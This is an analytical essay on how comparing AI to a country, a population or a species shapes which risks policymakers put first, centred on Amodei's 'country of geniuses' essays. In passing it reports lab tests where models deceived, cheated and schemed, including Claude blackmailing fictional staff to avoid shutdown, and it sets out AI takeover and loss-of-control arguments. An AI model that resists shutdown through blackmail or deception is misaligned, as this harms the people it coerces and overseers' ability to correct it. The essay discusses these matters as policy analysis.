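# How comparing advanced AI to nations, populations and other actors shapes which risks get priority

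## How a comparison selects risks

Writers often explain advanced artificial intelligence (AI) by comparing it to something more familiar. Some compare it to electricity or a tool, and others to something that acts. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes of a country of geniuses, and other writers have pictured AI as a wave of immigrants, a foreign rival or a bureaucracy. A comparison of AI to a nation, a population, a firm or a rival is an *actor comparison*. People already associate such actors with particular problems. Countries go to war, newcomers compete for jobs (or their neighbours fear that they will), and bureaucracies stop responding to the people they serve. So anyone who accepts the comparison has a list of worries before looking at any AI system.

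Legislators, companies and research funders cannot work on every risk at once, so they put some first. *Risk prioritisation* is the order in which risks receive attention, money, staff and legislation. Comparisons may influence that order, but it is hard to tell how much, because the people who choose a comparison often have their priorities already. The ideas that help answer this question come mostly from linguistics, communication research and the study of social policy, and most are decades older than the AI systems they now help to describe.

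### Source, target and entailment

George Lakoff and Mark Johnson gave the basic account in *Metaphors We Live By* (1980), where they argued that metaphor is primarily a matter of thought and action, and only secondarily of words. Their opening example is argument as war. English speakers attack positions, defend claims and shoot down objections. They also treat the other person as an opponent, plan a strategy, and win or lose. Lakoff and Johnson then imagine a culture that treats argument as a dance, with performers who aim for balance and grace. They suspect that outsiders would hardly recognise this as arguing.

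Researchers in conceptual metaphor theory, which grew from this book, call the familiar thing (war) the *source* and the thing it describes (argument) the *target*. In a later definition in *Metaphor and Psychoanalysis*, Lakoff treats the link between them as a mapping in the mathematical sense. For example, when people think of love as a journey, the lovers correspond to travellers, the relationship to a vehicle and their common goals to destinations.

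An *entailment* is a conclusion that someone carries across from source to target. If time is money, then time is a limited and valuable resource, because money is, and people can waste, budget or invest it. The fit is never complete, since a borrower can return money but not an hour. When the source has many features, most of them are not carried over. Many writers on AI take seriously the entailment that AI can be hostile because countries can be, but nobody infers anything about AI from countries' postal services or national anthems. Someone has chosen, perhaps without noticing, which facts about countries count.

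Each comparison hides part of its subject. Two people who think of their argument as a fight can lose sight of the cooperation in it, such as the time each gives the other. In politics, the consequences are larger. When President Jimmy Carter called the energy crisis "the moral equivalent of war", the phrase implied an enemy, a threat to national security and a demand for sacrifice. In the same years, the energy analyst Amory Lovins described the crisis as a choice between a "hard" path of fossil fuels and nuclear power and a "soft" path of renewables. Carter's framing drew attention to getting enough energy, while Lovins's drew attention to capital costs, environmental damage and which fuels need military protection.

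### Frames and problem-setting

A comparison matters politically because it can supply a *frame*. Robert Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defined framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient, or easier to notice and remember. The selection promotes a particular definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy, and often all four. His example is the cold war frame in American news. In this frame, certain foreign events, such as civil wars, were the problem, communist rebels were the cause, the rebels' atheistic aggression was the moral wrong, and American support for the other side was the remedy.

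A frame can influence people's choices without using a metaphor. Entman's best-known evidence is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 lives. One programme had a certain outcome, and the other was a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everybody. When the certain outcome was described as 200 people being saved, 72% chose it, but only 22% did when the same outcome was described as 400 people dying.

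A frame's omissions can matter as much as its contents. Entman observes that before the Gulf War, American news coverage offered two remedies for Iraq's aggression against Kuwait, either war soon or sanctions probably followed by war. Politicians argued over those two. Because the frame excluded negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, the idea got little publicity and few supporters, so leaders felt no pressure to discuss it. Even opponents in a heated dispute can share one description of the problem, as they seem to in some disputes about AI. Entman cautions, though, that finding a frame in a text does not show that readers absorbed it, and that readers with firm views may disregard it.

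In his chapter *Generative metaphor* (1979), Donald Schön argued that social policy is less about solving problems than about setting them, which means deciding what the problem is. People set problems by telling stories about what has gone wrong, and these stories come from metaphors. Schön called a metaphor generative when it carries a way of seeing from one area of experience to another and so produces a new perspective. He wrote that people already think about social policy through "pervasive, tacit generative metaphors". A metaphor may therefore determine what counts as a solution before anyone compares solutions.

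### Five steps, and a slum in Washington

Together, these accounts describe a process in which a speaker chooses a source, chooses whose viewpoint to see it from, carries its implications over to the target, lists the dangers that follow, and proposes remedies. The choice of viewpoint is the easiest step to overlook because speakers rarely state it. Daniel Stone (2026), in *Narrative Frames*, comes close to describing this choice when he notes that a war metaphor places the reader opposite an opponent, while a journey metaphor makes the reader a traveller with obstacles ahead.

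Schön's own example was urban housing, which planners could see either as a disease to cure or as a natural community to protect. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Berman v. Parker* (1954) illustrates the disease view. Under a 1945 Act, a public agency in Washington, D.C. set out to buy up and redevelop a district called Area B. The owners of a department store there sued to keep their building and lost.

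The comparison to disease appears in the statute, which authorised the agency to eliminate "blight", originally a word for a disease of plants, but defined neither "slums" nor "blighted areas". The Court, reporting the planners' beliefs, described a district that might revert to a slum "as though possessed of a congenital disease".

The opinion describes Area B as the planners and the city's Director of Health saw it. The area had 5,012 residents, 97.5% of them Black. The opinion includes their number but not what they thought of the plan. It includes the store owners' view, which the court dismissed as an attempt to replace Congress's standard of public need with the landowner's.

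The comparison to disease also implies that the problem will return if treatment stops halfway, that treating the symptoms won't cure it, and that healthy tissue may have to be removed along with the sick. The planners thought that taking down bad buildings one at a time "would be only a palliative".

The dangers that follow from that are relapse, a "cycle of decay", and the spread of sickness, crime and immorality. Breaking up a neighbourhood of five thousand people is not among them. The plan reserved at least a third of the new dwellings for low rents, at no more than $17 per room a month, but the opinion does not address how many of the old residents could return or where they would live in the meantime. The planners' remedy was to redesign the whole area, so sound buildings were taken too, including a department store where nobody lived.

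If the slum is instead seen as a natural community, as a resident might see it, the comparison draws attention to the ties between neighbours, churches and shops, which take years to grow and which no agency can rebuild on demand. The chief danger is then demolition, and the remedy is to repair the houses and keep the people in them.

The disease metaphor does not explain everything in this case. Surveys had found 64.3% of the dwellings beyond repair and 57.8% with outside toilets, which would trouble anyone, whatever comparison they favoured. The Court's legal reasoning rested on deference to Congress and did not need the metaphor. The disease comparison best fits the move from bad buildings to a bad *area*, but the planners also had literal reasons for that move, such as a lack of parks and an outmoded street pattern. We cannot tell from the opinion whether the metaphor led them to area-wide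 clearance or only gave them a good way to defend it.

People who already want clearance, a ban or a subsidy sometimes work backwards, looking for a comparison that leads to that remedy. Psychologists have run experiments on whether audiences accept the remedy a comparison suggests, for instance by describing crime as a beast.

### Three kinds of risk

Much of the argument over actor comparisons concerns three kinds of danger. A *security risk* is harm from hostile states, misuse, or AI systems that escape human control. For example, a criminal gang might use a model to break into a hospital's computers. An *economic risk* is harm to jobs, output or financial stability across the whole economy, as when firms across a country replace their office staff with AI within two years and unemployment doubles. A *distributional effect* is a change in who gains and who loses, between owners and workers,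 groups or countries. AI might raise national income, for instance, while wages fall and the gains go to people who own shares in AI companies.

Economic risks and distributional effects are different, though both involve money and jobs. In the example of falling wages, the total goes up, so a finance ministry that tracked only growth and employment could report good results every quarter. Distributional effects can also be beneficial, as they would be if cheap AI tutoring helped poor pupils more than rich ones.

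The same event can look like a different risk depending on who is looking. If one country pulled far ahead in AI, a general in a neighbouring country would see a military threat, a finance minister would see falling exports and perhaps a recession, and a development economist would see income moving from poor countries to a rich one. The choice of viewpoint can therefore change which risks come first, even when everyone accepts the same comparison.

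### What catalogues of AI comparisons contain

In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* (2023), Matthijs Maas groups 55 comparisons for AI under five themes. These are what AI is (a brain, an alien, a black box), how it works (an evolutionary process, autocomplete on steroids), how people relate to it (an animal, a slave, a child of the human mind), what people use it for (a weapon, a judge, a substitute for labour) and its side effects (a pollutant).

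Maas's list includes "software" and "autonomous system", which most people would call plain descriptions. He includes them on the grounds that plain terms can steer policy too. He cites research by Krafft and colleagues, who found that AI researchers tend to define AI by its technical functions, while policymakers more often define it by human-like performance, a habit that might tilt policy towards future threats.

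Maas notes what each entry emphasises to policymakers. He does not sort the entries by kind of risk, but some are easy to sort that way.

| Comparison | What it emphasises, according to Maas | Kind of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon | Proliferation, terror attacks, geopolitical effects | Security |
| Critical strategic asset | Races between states, global proliferation | Security |
| Substitute for labour | Retraining, compensation, economic disruption | Economic, partly distributional |
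| Generally enabling technology, such as electricity | Use across all sectors, the value of capital against labour, inequality | Distributional |

Inequality appears only in the row for electricity, which sounds like the mildest of the four comparisons. Many other comparisons fit none of the three kinds. Comparing AI to a judge raises questions of due process, and comparing it to a moral patient (a being whose welfare counts) raises questions about what people owe it.

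Maas also distinguishes five stages of policymaking at which a metaphor can have an effect. The first is invention. Soviet philosophers in the 1950s rejected the analogy between man and machine, Soviet science came to treat computers as "tools to think with", and the Academy of Sciences did not recognise the label "AI" until 1987. The next stage is the study of a technology's effects, where a metaphor influences which scholars get involved. The likeness between software code and legal text, for example, drew lawyers to examine what code does to society. A metaphor can also help to put an issue on the regulatory agenda. Campaigners who emphasised gruesome injuries won support for bans on blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines, but had less success when they campaigned against "killer robots".

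Once an issue is on the agenda, the metaphor affects which policy tools officials consider. If they see AI as a product, product-safety law seems to cover it, but that law misses risks that arise while a company is still developing a system, and damage to fundamental rights that doesn't look like consumer harm. The metaphor has its last effect in legislatures and courts. Artists who sued the makers of the image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney called the systems "sophisticated collage tools", which suggests copying. Some critics of the suit instead compared them to an art inspector who measures every picture and keeps none, which suggests fair use.

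Most of the evidence for this five-stage account comes from case histories, where it is hard to separate a metaphor's effect from the interests of the people using it. For more than a decade, the American armed forces described the internet as "cyberspace", a domain of conflict alongside land, sea, air and outer space. Maas links that language to the creation of US Cyber Command, but armed forces that wanted such a command would have had good reason to talk that way.

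Maas does not name one right comparison. In his view, a metaphor cannot be wrong, "only more tenuous and more or less suitable" for some set of values or regulatory purpose. His clearest example is data. Calling data "oil" presents it as a commodity that belongs to whoever extracts it and that states may fight over, and draws attention away from where it came from. Calling it "sunlight" suggests a common resource that everyone should share, with some loss of privacy. Calling it "labour" suggests that the people who produced it have a claim to it. An official who worries about foreign competitors and a lawyer who represents gig workers could therefore choose different metaphors, each suitable for its purpose.

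This seems right about comparisons taken whole, but people who use them are still responsible for the specific claims they imply. The artists' collage comparison implied that the models store compressed copies of the training images, and critics replied that they do not. That claim is true or false regardless of anyone's purpose. Maas himself warns that an analogy can mislead by suggesting that a technology has features it lacks. The better reading of his position is that people should judge the choice of comparison by its purpose and each claim it implies by the facts. The questions he proposes for officials suit the first task: which features does a metaphor emphasize, which does it hide, what follows from hiding them, and what other metaphor could someone have used?

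Stone's March 2026 paper offers a more general tool, a standard list for labelling the metaphors in any political text. He took 685 metaphors from MetaNet, a database that continues Lakoff and Johnson's original list, grouped them by hand by theme, and checked the groups against 82 published studies of political language. This produced 49 "narrative frames": 22 main ones, such as war, journey and machine, and 27 variants, such as race under journey. Frames can combine, so that war and race together make an arms race. (His method section swaps the usual labels, with "argument" as the source and "war" as the target.) The studies are all in English, and Stone leaves it to future work to test whether other coders would sort the metaphors the same way.

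Neither Stone's 49 frames nor Maas's 55 comparisons include a country or a migrant population. The nearest entry in Maas's list likens AI to markets, bureaucracies and democracies. Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI* (2025), a survey of recent work, lists the related language of AI safety and security among the gaps in metaphor research. Its example is a headline in which Anthropic's chief executive warned that without guardrails AI could be on a dangerous path. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy, wondered whether guardrails would help on a dangerous path, or whether it would be better to take a different one.

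## AI as a country of geniuses

Amodei introduced the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay about what the world might look like if everything went right with AI. The phrase summed up the AI he had in mind, which he thought could transform five areas: physical health, mental health, poverty, peace and government, and work and meaning.

In that essay the country is in effect a very large research staff. Amodei used a method from economics to estimate how much it would speed up science. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so once it runs out of planes, more pilots add little. He argued that the benefit of extra intelligence also depends on other things. Cells grow at their own speed, particle physicists lack the data to choose between their theories, chaotic systems are hard to predict, laws and habits slow adoption, and nothing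 travels faster than light. Still, he guessed that with many more talented researchers, biology's most important discoveries could come at least ten times as often. He observed that a few people make most of these discoveries, often years later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.

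In January 2026, Amodei repeated his definition almost word for word in *The Adolescence of Technology*, but this time he used it to identify dangers. Both essays compare AI to a country of geniuses, but from different viewpoints. The 2024 essay treats the reader as someone with diseases to cure who would welcome the country's help, while the 2026 essay casts the reader as a national security adviser who has just learned that the country exists. The two essays are a clear example of how the choice of viewpoint affects whether the same comparison draws attention to benefits or dangers, though Amodei may have picked each viewpoint to suit a subject he had already chosen.

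When Amodei used the comparison a second time, he paid less attention to the limits on intelligence. He repeated that the physical world might slow the AI down, but he did not work through the other limits when he considered whether the country could conquer its neighbours. If slow experiments delay a cancer cure, they should also delay a new weapon. His answer for biological weapons is that a pathogen spreads by itself, while people have to organise detection and vaccination.

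### Which properties AI has now

Amodei defines *powerful AI* by six properties. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and can prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels. It can do anything a remote worker can do with a computer and an internet connection. It works on its own for hours, days or weeks, as a smart employee would. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies can work separately or together.

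As of December 2026, AI systems can prove open conjectures. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A month later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounted these releases in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026).

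AI models are doing less well at ordinary professional work. The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks drawn from its own work and graded the results by hand. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), it reported that no model met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. Epoch AI's standard is only one organisation's, but it is close to what Amodei meant by a smart employee.

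There is less evidence on teamwork. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) describes how dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. That is long, coordinated work, but the definition calls for millions of agents. Current systems therefore meet the definition in mathematics, partly meet it on long tasks with clear goals, and fall short of it as all-round colleagues.

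### Fifty million people at ten times the speed

Amodei asks his readers to imagine 50 million people, each much more capable than any Nobel laureate. Hagens notes in *A Country of Geniuses* that this is slightly more than the population of Spain. But these "people" are copies of an AI that works faster than humans. At 10 times human speed, they would do the work of 500 million people, and at 100 times, the work of 5 billion, which is more than the world's entire workforce. Amodei is inconsistent about the speed. His definition gives 10 to 100 times human speed, and he introduces the adviser by describing AI that operates hundreds of times faster than humans, but he then assumes the country takes only ten actions for each human one. At that speed, the adviser faces the equivalent of 500 million people.

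The multiplication treats one copy at ten times human speed as equal to ten people. That is right for work that people can divide up and do side by side, such as checking a million contracts. When each step depends on the one before, greater speed helps but extra copies do not. Neither shortens a step that consists of waiting. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, four of them spent thinking and six spent waiting for cells, animals and patients to respond. At 100 times human speed, the four years shrink to about two weeks, but the drug still takes about six years, however many geniuses the country has. In the 2024 essay, Amodei answers that many discoveries do not depend on one another, so researchers could pursue hundreds at once. That would produce more drugs but would not make any single drug much quicker to develop.

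The sum also counts 50 million copies as equal to 50 million different minds. Copies of one model are likely to share blind spots, so the thousandth copy to review a proof may add nothing to the first. On the other hand, a copy can run all 168 hours of the week, about four times as long as someone with a 40-hour job works, and counting those hours would raise the totals to about 2 billion and 20 billion. A range this wide supports little beyond the conclusion that the workforce would be enormous.

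### What the adviser worries about

In Amodei's scenario, an adviser learns that the country will "materialize somewhere in the world in ~2027". Amodei lists five things the adviser should worry about, and most of the essay discusses them and what people could do about each.

| Class of risk | The adviser's question | Amodei's main remedies in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Is the country hostile, and could it dominate the world? | Better training of a model's character, tools for looking inside models, monitoring, transparency laws |
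| Misuse for destruction | Could terrorists use some of its people? | Filters that block help with biological weapons, screening of gene orders, defences against disease, targeted laws |
| Misuse for seizing power | Does a dictator or a company control it? | No chips for China's government, AI for democracies' defence, limits on domestic surveillance and propaganda, scrutiny of AI companies |
| Economic disruption | Could it cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth just by trading peacefully? | Better data on jobs, new roles for existing staff, philanthropy, progressive taxation |
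| Indirect effects | Could very rapid change destabilise societies? | Mostly AI's own help in foreseeing and preventing problems |

The country plays a different role in each row: a sovereign power with its own aims, a band of mercenaries, somebody's possession, a trading partner, and a source of inventions that other people have to live with. The first three questions are about who controls it.

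On autonomy, Amodei argues that some of AI models' many odd behaviours could turn out to be both persistent and destructive, because models are intelligent, hard to control and able to pursue a goal for longer and longer. This is a more modest claim than the view that training will inevitably produce AI that seeks power because power helps with almost any goal. He thinks people who hold that view mistake a vague conceptual argument for proof. He also rejects the view that a model trained to obey, like a robot vacuum cleaner, has no source of hostile impulses. He cites laboratory tests in which models deceived, cheated and schemed. In one of them Claude, Anthropic's model, learned that it faced a shutdown and sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the switch.

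Amodei argues that AI could give people who want to use biological weapons the ability to do so. Anyone who could release a plague today probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose, and few such people want to kill millions. An AI system that coached an unskilled, angry person through the whole process would remove this protection. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that models were perhaps already doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. Other defences are also weak. In an MIT study Amodei cites, 36 of 38 gene-synthesis companies fulfilled an order that contained the sequence of the 1918 flu.

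AI could help someone seize power through armed drones, mass surveillance, personalised propaganda and strategic advice from a "virtual Bismarck". Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, which fits the idea of AI as a contest between rival powers. He ranks democracies that lead in AI second, followed by other undemocratic states with large data centres and then AI companies. He admits that including AI companies is awkward because he runs one.

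He also discusses jobs and inequality at length. He repeats his prediction that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. When machines took over farming, workers moved to factories. He argues that AI will spread through finance, consulting and law at the same time, so a graduate shut out of one could not easily switch to another, and that it will also be good at whatever new jobs appear. He fears that people of lower cognitive ability could become an unemployed or very badly paid "underclass". He notes that John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of American GDP, which today would be $600 billion, and that Elon Musk already has about $700 billion. He adds that most citizens may lose their influence over government if the economy no longer needs them.

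The adviser considers the economic question, though, only if the country "is not a security threat" in any of the first three ways, and Amodei opens his economic discussion by setting security aside or assuming that somebody has solved it. In practice the harms would overlap, as he recognises near the end when he warns that job losses may force governments to face the other dangers amid public anger.

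Amodei's economic remedies are also softer than the laws and export ban he wants for security. He begins with voluntary steps that companies and rich people could take, such as moving staff to new roles or giving money away. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged 80% of their wealth. He then turns to taxation, which he thinks a problem this large will need, and describes all these measures as ways to buy time. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, nonetheless thought the essay was more worth reading for its remedies than for its warnings.

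### Will, arrival and borders

A country usually has one government, so an adviser can sensibly ask what the country wants. Amodei assumes this in his first question, which asks about "the intentions and goals of this country". But he also writes that the analogy is "not perfect", because the geniuses could have anything from complete obedience to strange and alien motives. In everyday use, millions of customers also give copies of the same model conflicting instructions. For example, one model may draft letters for both sides of a divorce.

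Amodei still has a reason to expect some unity. AI companies share training methods, and perhaps nearly all systems will descend from a few base models, so they may fail in the same way at the same time. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On the Adolescence of Technology*, goes further and expects copies of one model to be "essentially perfectly coordinated", because they would be good enough at decision theory to manage it. But systems can fail alike without coordinating, as cars with the same faulty brakes do. To behave like a country, the copies would need a common aim that persisted across all their different instructions. Comparing them to a country assumes they have such an aim, but researchers have to test for it in each model.

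It is also doubtful that the country of geniuses would arrive suddenly. Amodei describes AI's progress as smooth, and his plan to pass transparency laws now and stricter ones as evidence comes in only makes sense if there is time to learn. AI's record in 2026 also suggests a staggered arrival, since its ability in mathematics seems well ahead of its ability in office work. Still, a few years can fairly be called sudden for a legislature. Amodei made much the same point in a June 2026 essay, where he wrote that Congress may need several years to pass a law and that AI could go from a plaything to the whole country of geniuses in that time.

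A related assumption is that the country stays much the same. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei considers only genius-level AI and implies that progress then mostly stops. He argues that such a country would immediately go on to build better AI. One reader of his post disagreed, arguing that AI clearly smarter than humans would see the danger of building something much smarter than itself and would wait until it knew how to control the result.

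The comparison fits worst on borders. A foreign country lies outside the adviser's jurisdiction, so the adviser's government is left with espionage, deterrence and embargoes. A data centre stands on some state's soil, draws power from its grid and belongs to a company that its courts can fine. Amodei knows this, and his ranking of possible tyrants is a list of owners. But the image makes it easy to forget ownership and how it affects the distribution of income. A country's income goes largely to its inhabitants, while the geniuses' income would go to whoever owned them. Amodei himself is reasoning about firms rather than a country when he estimates that AI and chip companies might together earn $3 trillion a year and be worth $30 trillion.

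The essay's title instead compares humanity to an adolescent. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence* turns this into a teenager with the keys to a supercar. In that comparison, the risk comes from the driver's immaturity, and there is no need to consider whether the AI has goals of its own.

### The same country, seen by a labour minister

If the report about 50 million geniuses went to a labour minister instead, the minister would first ask which jobs the geniuses would take, how soon and at what price, and what would happen to recent graduates. Jobs, fourth on the adviser's list, would become the first concern. The country would also look less like a state and more like a workforce. Hagens makes this shift when he calls the metaphor useful and then restates it in "cognitive worker equivalents", and the technology critic Tristan Harris similarly describes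 AI as immigrants.

A finance minister would look at the footnote where Amodei puts the total value of labour at $60 trillion a year and reaches his $3 trillion figure by imagining a company that supplies a quarter of that labour at a fifth of the human cost. These figures imply that $3 trillion of AI services has replaced $15 trillion of human work, and the minister would want to know who gets the other $12 trillion. Customers might get some of it through lower prices, firms that buy AI might keep some as profit, and some might return as wages in new jobs. Whether most people end up richer or poorer depends on how it is divided. Amodei uses the calculation only to estimate how large personal fortunes might grow. Many governments also raise much of their revenue from wages, so their revenue would fall just as claims for unemployment benefit rose.

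Neither minister would be likely to think of engineered viruses or a coup, so choosing a different official changes which risks get missed and which remedies seem serious. A security adviser sees progressive taxation as a side issue, while a finance minister sees it as the main instrument and the export ban on chips as another department's responsibility.

Some readers changed the viewpoint on their own. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) listed massive job loss first among Amodei's warnings and "AI with nation-state power" second. In Fortune, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) opened with the national security threat. Nolan, in *Minimum Standards for Taking AI Seriously*, mentioned the weapons and the surveillance, remarked that they "would be bad", and turned to jobs and wealth. Quartz counted the phrase 12 times in the essay and took its point to be that concentrated capability creates a strategic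 problem before a moral one. These articles support Entman's caution that readers need not adopt a text's frame, but they are too few to show how readers in general respond, and journalists have their own reasons to lead with jobs.

### The case for putting irreversible harm first

Amodei's ranking can be defended without relying on any comparison. Governments can borrow in a recession, retrain people who lose their jobs, and raise a tax next year if they fail to do so this year. They cannot bring back the victims of a plague, and a dictatorship with perfect surveillance might never fall. Amodei reasons this way about biological attacks, where the motive "only has to materialize once", and about AI-enabled autocracies, which he expects to be very hard to overthrow.

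An example with invented numbers illustrates the argument. A severe job shock has a 50% chance of happening and would do 100 units of damage, of which later policy could repair 80%. Its expected lasting damage is 0.5 × 100 × 0.2, or 10 units. A catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening and would do 1,000 units of damage, none of it repairable. Its expected lasting damage is 0.02 × 1,000, or 20 units, so it gets priority even though it is 25 times less likely. If policy could repair only half of the damage from the job shock, the shock's expected lasting damage would rise to 25 units and it would get priority instead.

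A lot therefore depends on how much of the economic harm governments could repair, and Amodei gives grounds for pessimism. A legislature can tax great fortunes only while voters still have power over it. If the owners of AI control policy and the economy no longer needs everyone else, as in the related comparison of AI to a source of wealth that frees rulers from their people, governments may never repair the harm. Some economic harms therefore belong with the irreversible ones, while many security harms, such as an ordinary cyberattack on a company, do not. The defence justifies giving priority to permanent harms, but not to security harms as a category.

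The defence also weakens the idea that the country image produced Amodei's priorities. The case about biological weapons doesn't depend on that image, since it requires only that an angry person have access to a skilled adviser. In his most recent essay on regulation, Amodei also recalls working on AI's risks by 2016, eight years before he published the phrase "country of geniuses".

### What reached the November outline

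*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, is the best guide to which of the five risks Amodei now wants Congress to act on. It proposes legislation built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. His language has shifted too. The term "speed limit" fits the introduction, which describes a treacherous stretch of a journey on which people must steer and slow down.

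Michael Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0* (2026) sets out the details. Companies would have to assess every frontier model from the moment they began training it or using it internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would check for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security dangers, and the government could block a training run as well as a release. To pace development, Amodei would rather hold back models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards than cap computing power. His speed limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day version.

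These measures are much stronger than those he wanted in January, when he favoured transparency laws as a first step and called it "fundamentally untenable" to stop or even substantially slow the technology. He still rejects a pause, but he now wants frontier AI development to slow down and wants a government agency to have the power to enforce this.

The outline deals directly with autonomy and misuse for destruction, and only partly with the seizure of power. Evaluators with an employee's access might notice a company misusing its own models, and Amodei still supports export controls on chips. But none of the five principles limits a government's own surveillance or drone armies, which he had wanted to restrict in January, and an agency that can forbid a training run has a new power itself. Amodei asks for a defined process to keep the agency's decisions from being arbitrary or secret.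 The principles don't address jobs, taxes, the ownership of wealth or the indirect effects, although slower progress at the frontier would give societies more time to deal with them.

A frontier safety proposal like this one would not normally include tax policy, but the public's fears go beyond what the outline covers. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) lists mass unemployment alongside extinction and cyberattacks among the concerns facing the Democrats, who take control of Congress in January.

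Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, slightly overstates the opposition when he says the proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, according to Parekh, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes, though with no role for government.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, was the most prominent opponent. He called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, for example through rules that only established companies can afford. He had argued this in more detail in October, against a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill covered any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety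 Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks said some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but thought it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

Anthropic does have an interest in rules that burden its rivals, and what Parekh describes as close to a license to train would be a high barrier to entry. But the California and New York laws that Anthropic supported exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. A capability threshold would also spare a small company with a weak model, though not one that built a dangerous model cheaply. The objection is a good reason to examine where the thresholds lie and who sets them, but it doesn't affect whether a model could help someone make a virus.

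Sacks also argues that worried companies can slow down without Washington's permission, as Bolt (2026) reports in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks says that fear of AI is "becoming a panic". Amodei had already answered the argument about slowing down in January. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of its models, so a competitor that dropped its filters would save money, and others would feel pressure to follow.

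Another criticism comes from people who want more regulation. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue that Washington is adding quick fixes for frontier AI on top of markets it never regulated properly. AI companies train their models on data from the web, social media and data brokers, run them on cloud infrastructure, and reach customers through search engines, browsers and app stores. A few large firms dominate those markets. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to rebuild the rules and create a new expert agency. A security adviser who thought of AI as a foreign country would have little reason to examine who controls the markets that AI companies depend on.

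## AI as immigrants, workers or a second species

The country of geniuses is also a very large new population. Other writers describe this population not as a country but as a second intelligent species, a wave of immigrants or cheap labour. The newcomers' numbers and talent are much the same in each comparison, but their relationship to everyone else differs. A rival species competes for control of the planet, immigrants join a society, and workers sell it their time.

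### A second species

Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) gives a detailed version of the species comparison. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that does well across a broad range of cognitive tasks. Ngo notes that humans control the world more than any other species does because their intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology. If AI systems become better at those things and don't want to obey, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem, because the future of gorillas now depends on what humans decide.

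Ngo divides the argument into four premises: people will build AI that is much more intelligent than they are, it will consist of autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals, those goals will conflict with what people want, and such AI will gain control of humanity's future. He claims only that there is a significant chance of all this happening unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it.

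He judges each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, and is most confident that people will build such AI and least confident that it will pursue large-scale goals. All four premises have to hold, so moderate doubts about each can make the conclusion much less likely than any single premise. To use invented numbers, if the chance is 90% for superior intelligence, 60% for large-scale goals, 70% for a conflict with human wishes and 80% for loss of control, the chance of all four is about 30%.

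Ngo thinks a chance of catastrophe well short of certainty is enough to justify serious work, and he uses an analogy from Russell to explain why. If people received a message from space that aliens would land within a century, they could doubt the message, and doubt that the aliens were hostile, and still think it sensible to prepare. Ngo warns against extending this reasoning to tiny probabilities. If the chance were really far below 1%, he writes, the arguments would probably contain some basic confusion, which researchers should clear up first.

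The word "species" matters most to the premise about goals, which is the one Ngo trusts least. Every living species descends from ancestors that survived and reproduced, so a reader who pictures AI as a species will expect it to want survival, territory and offspring. Engineers produce AI by training it, which may or may not give it aims like these. Ngo concedes that his arguments about goals may rely too much on anthropomorphism. He defends them by arguing that humans got where they are through a relentless drive to survive and thrive as well as intelligence, so anyone forecasting what AI will do has to think about its motives somehow.

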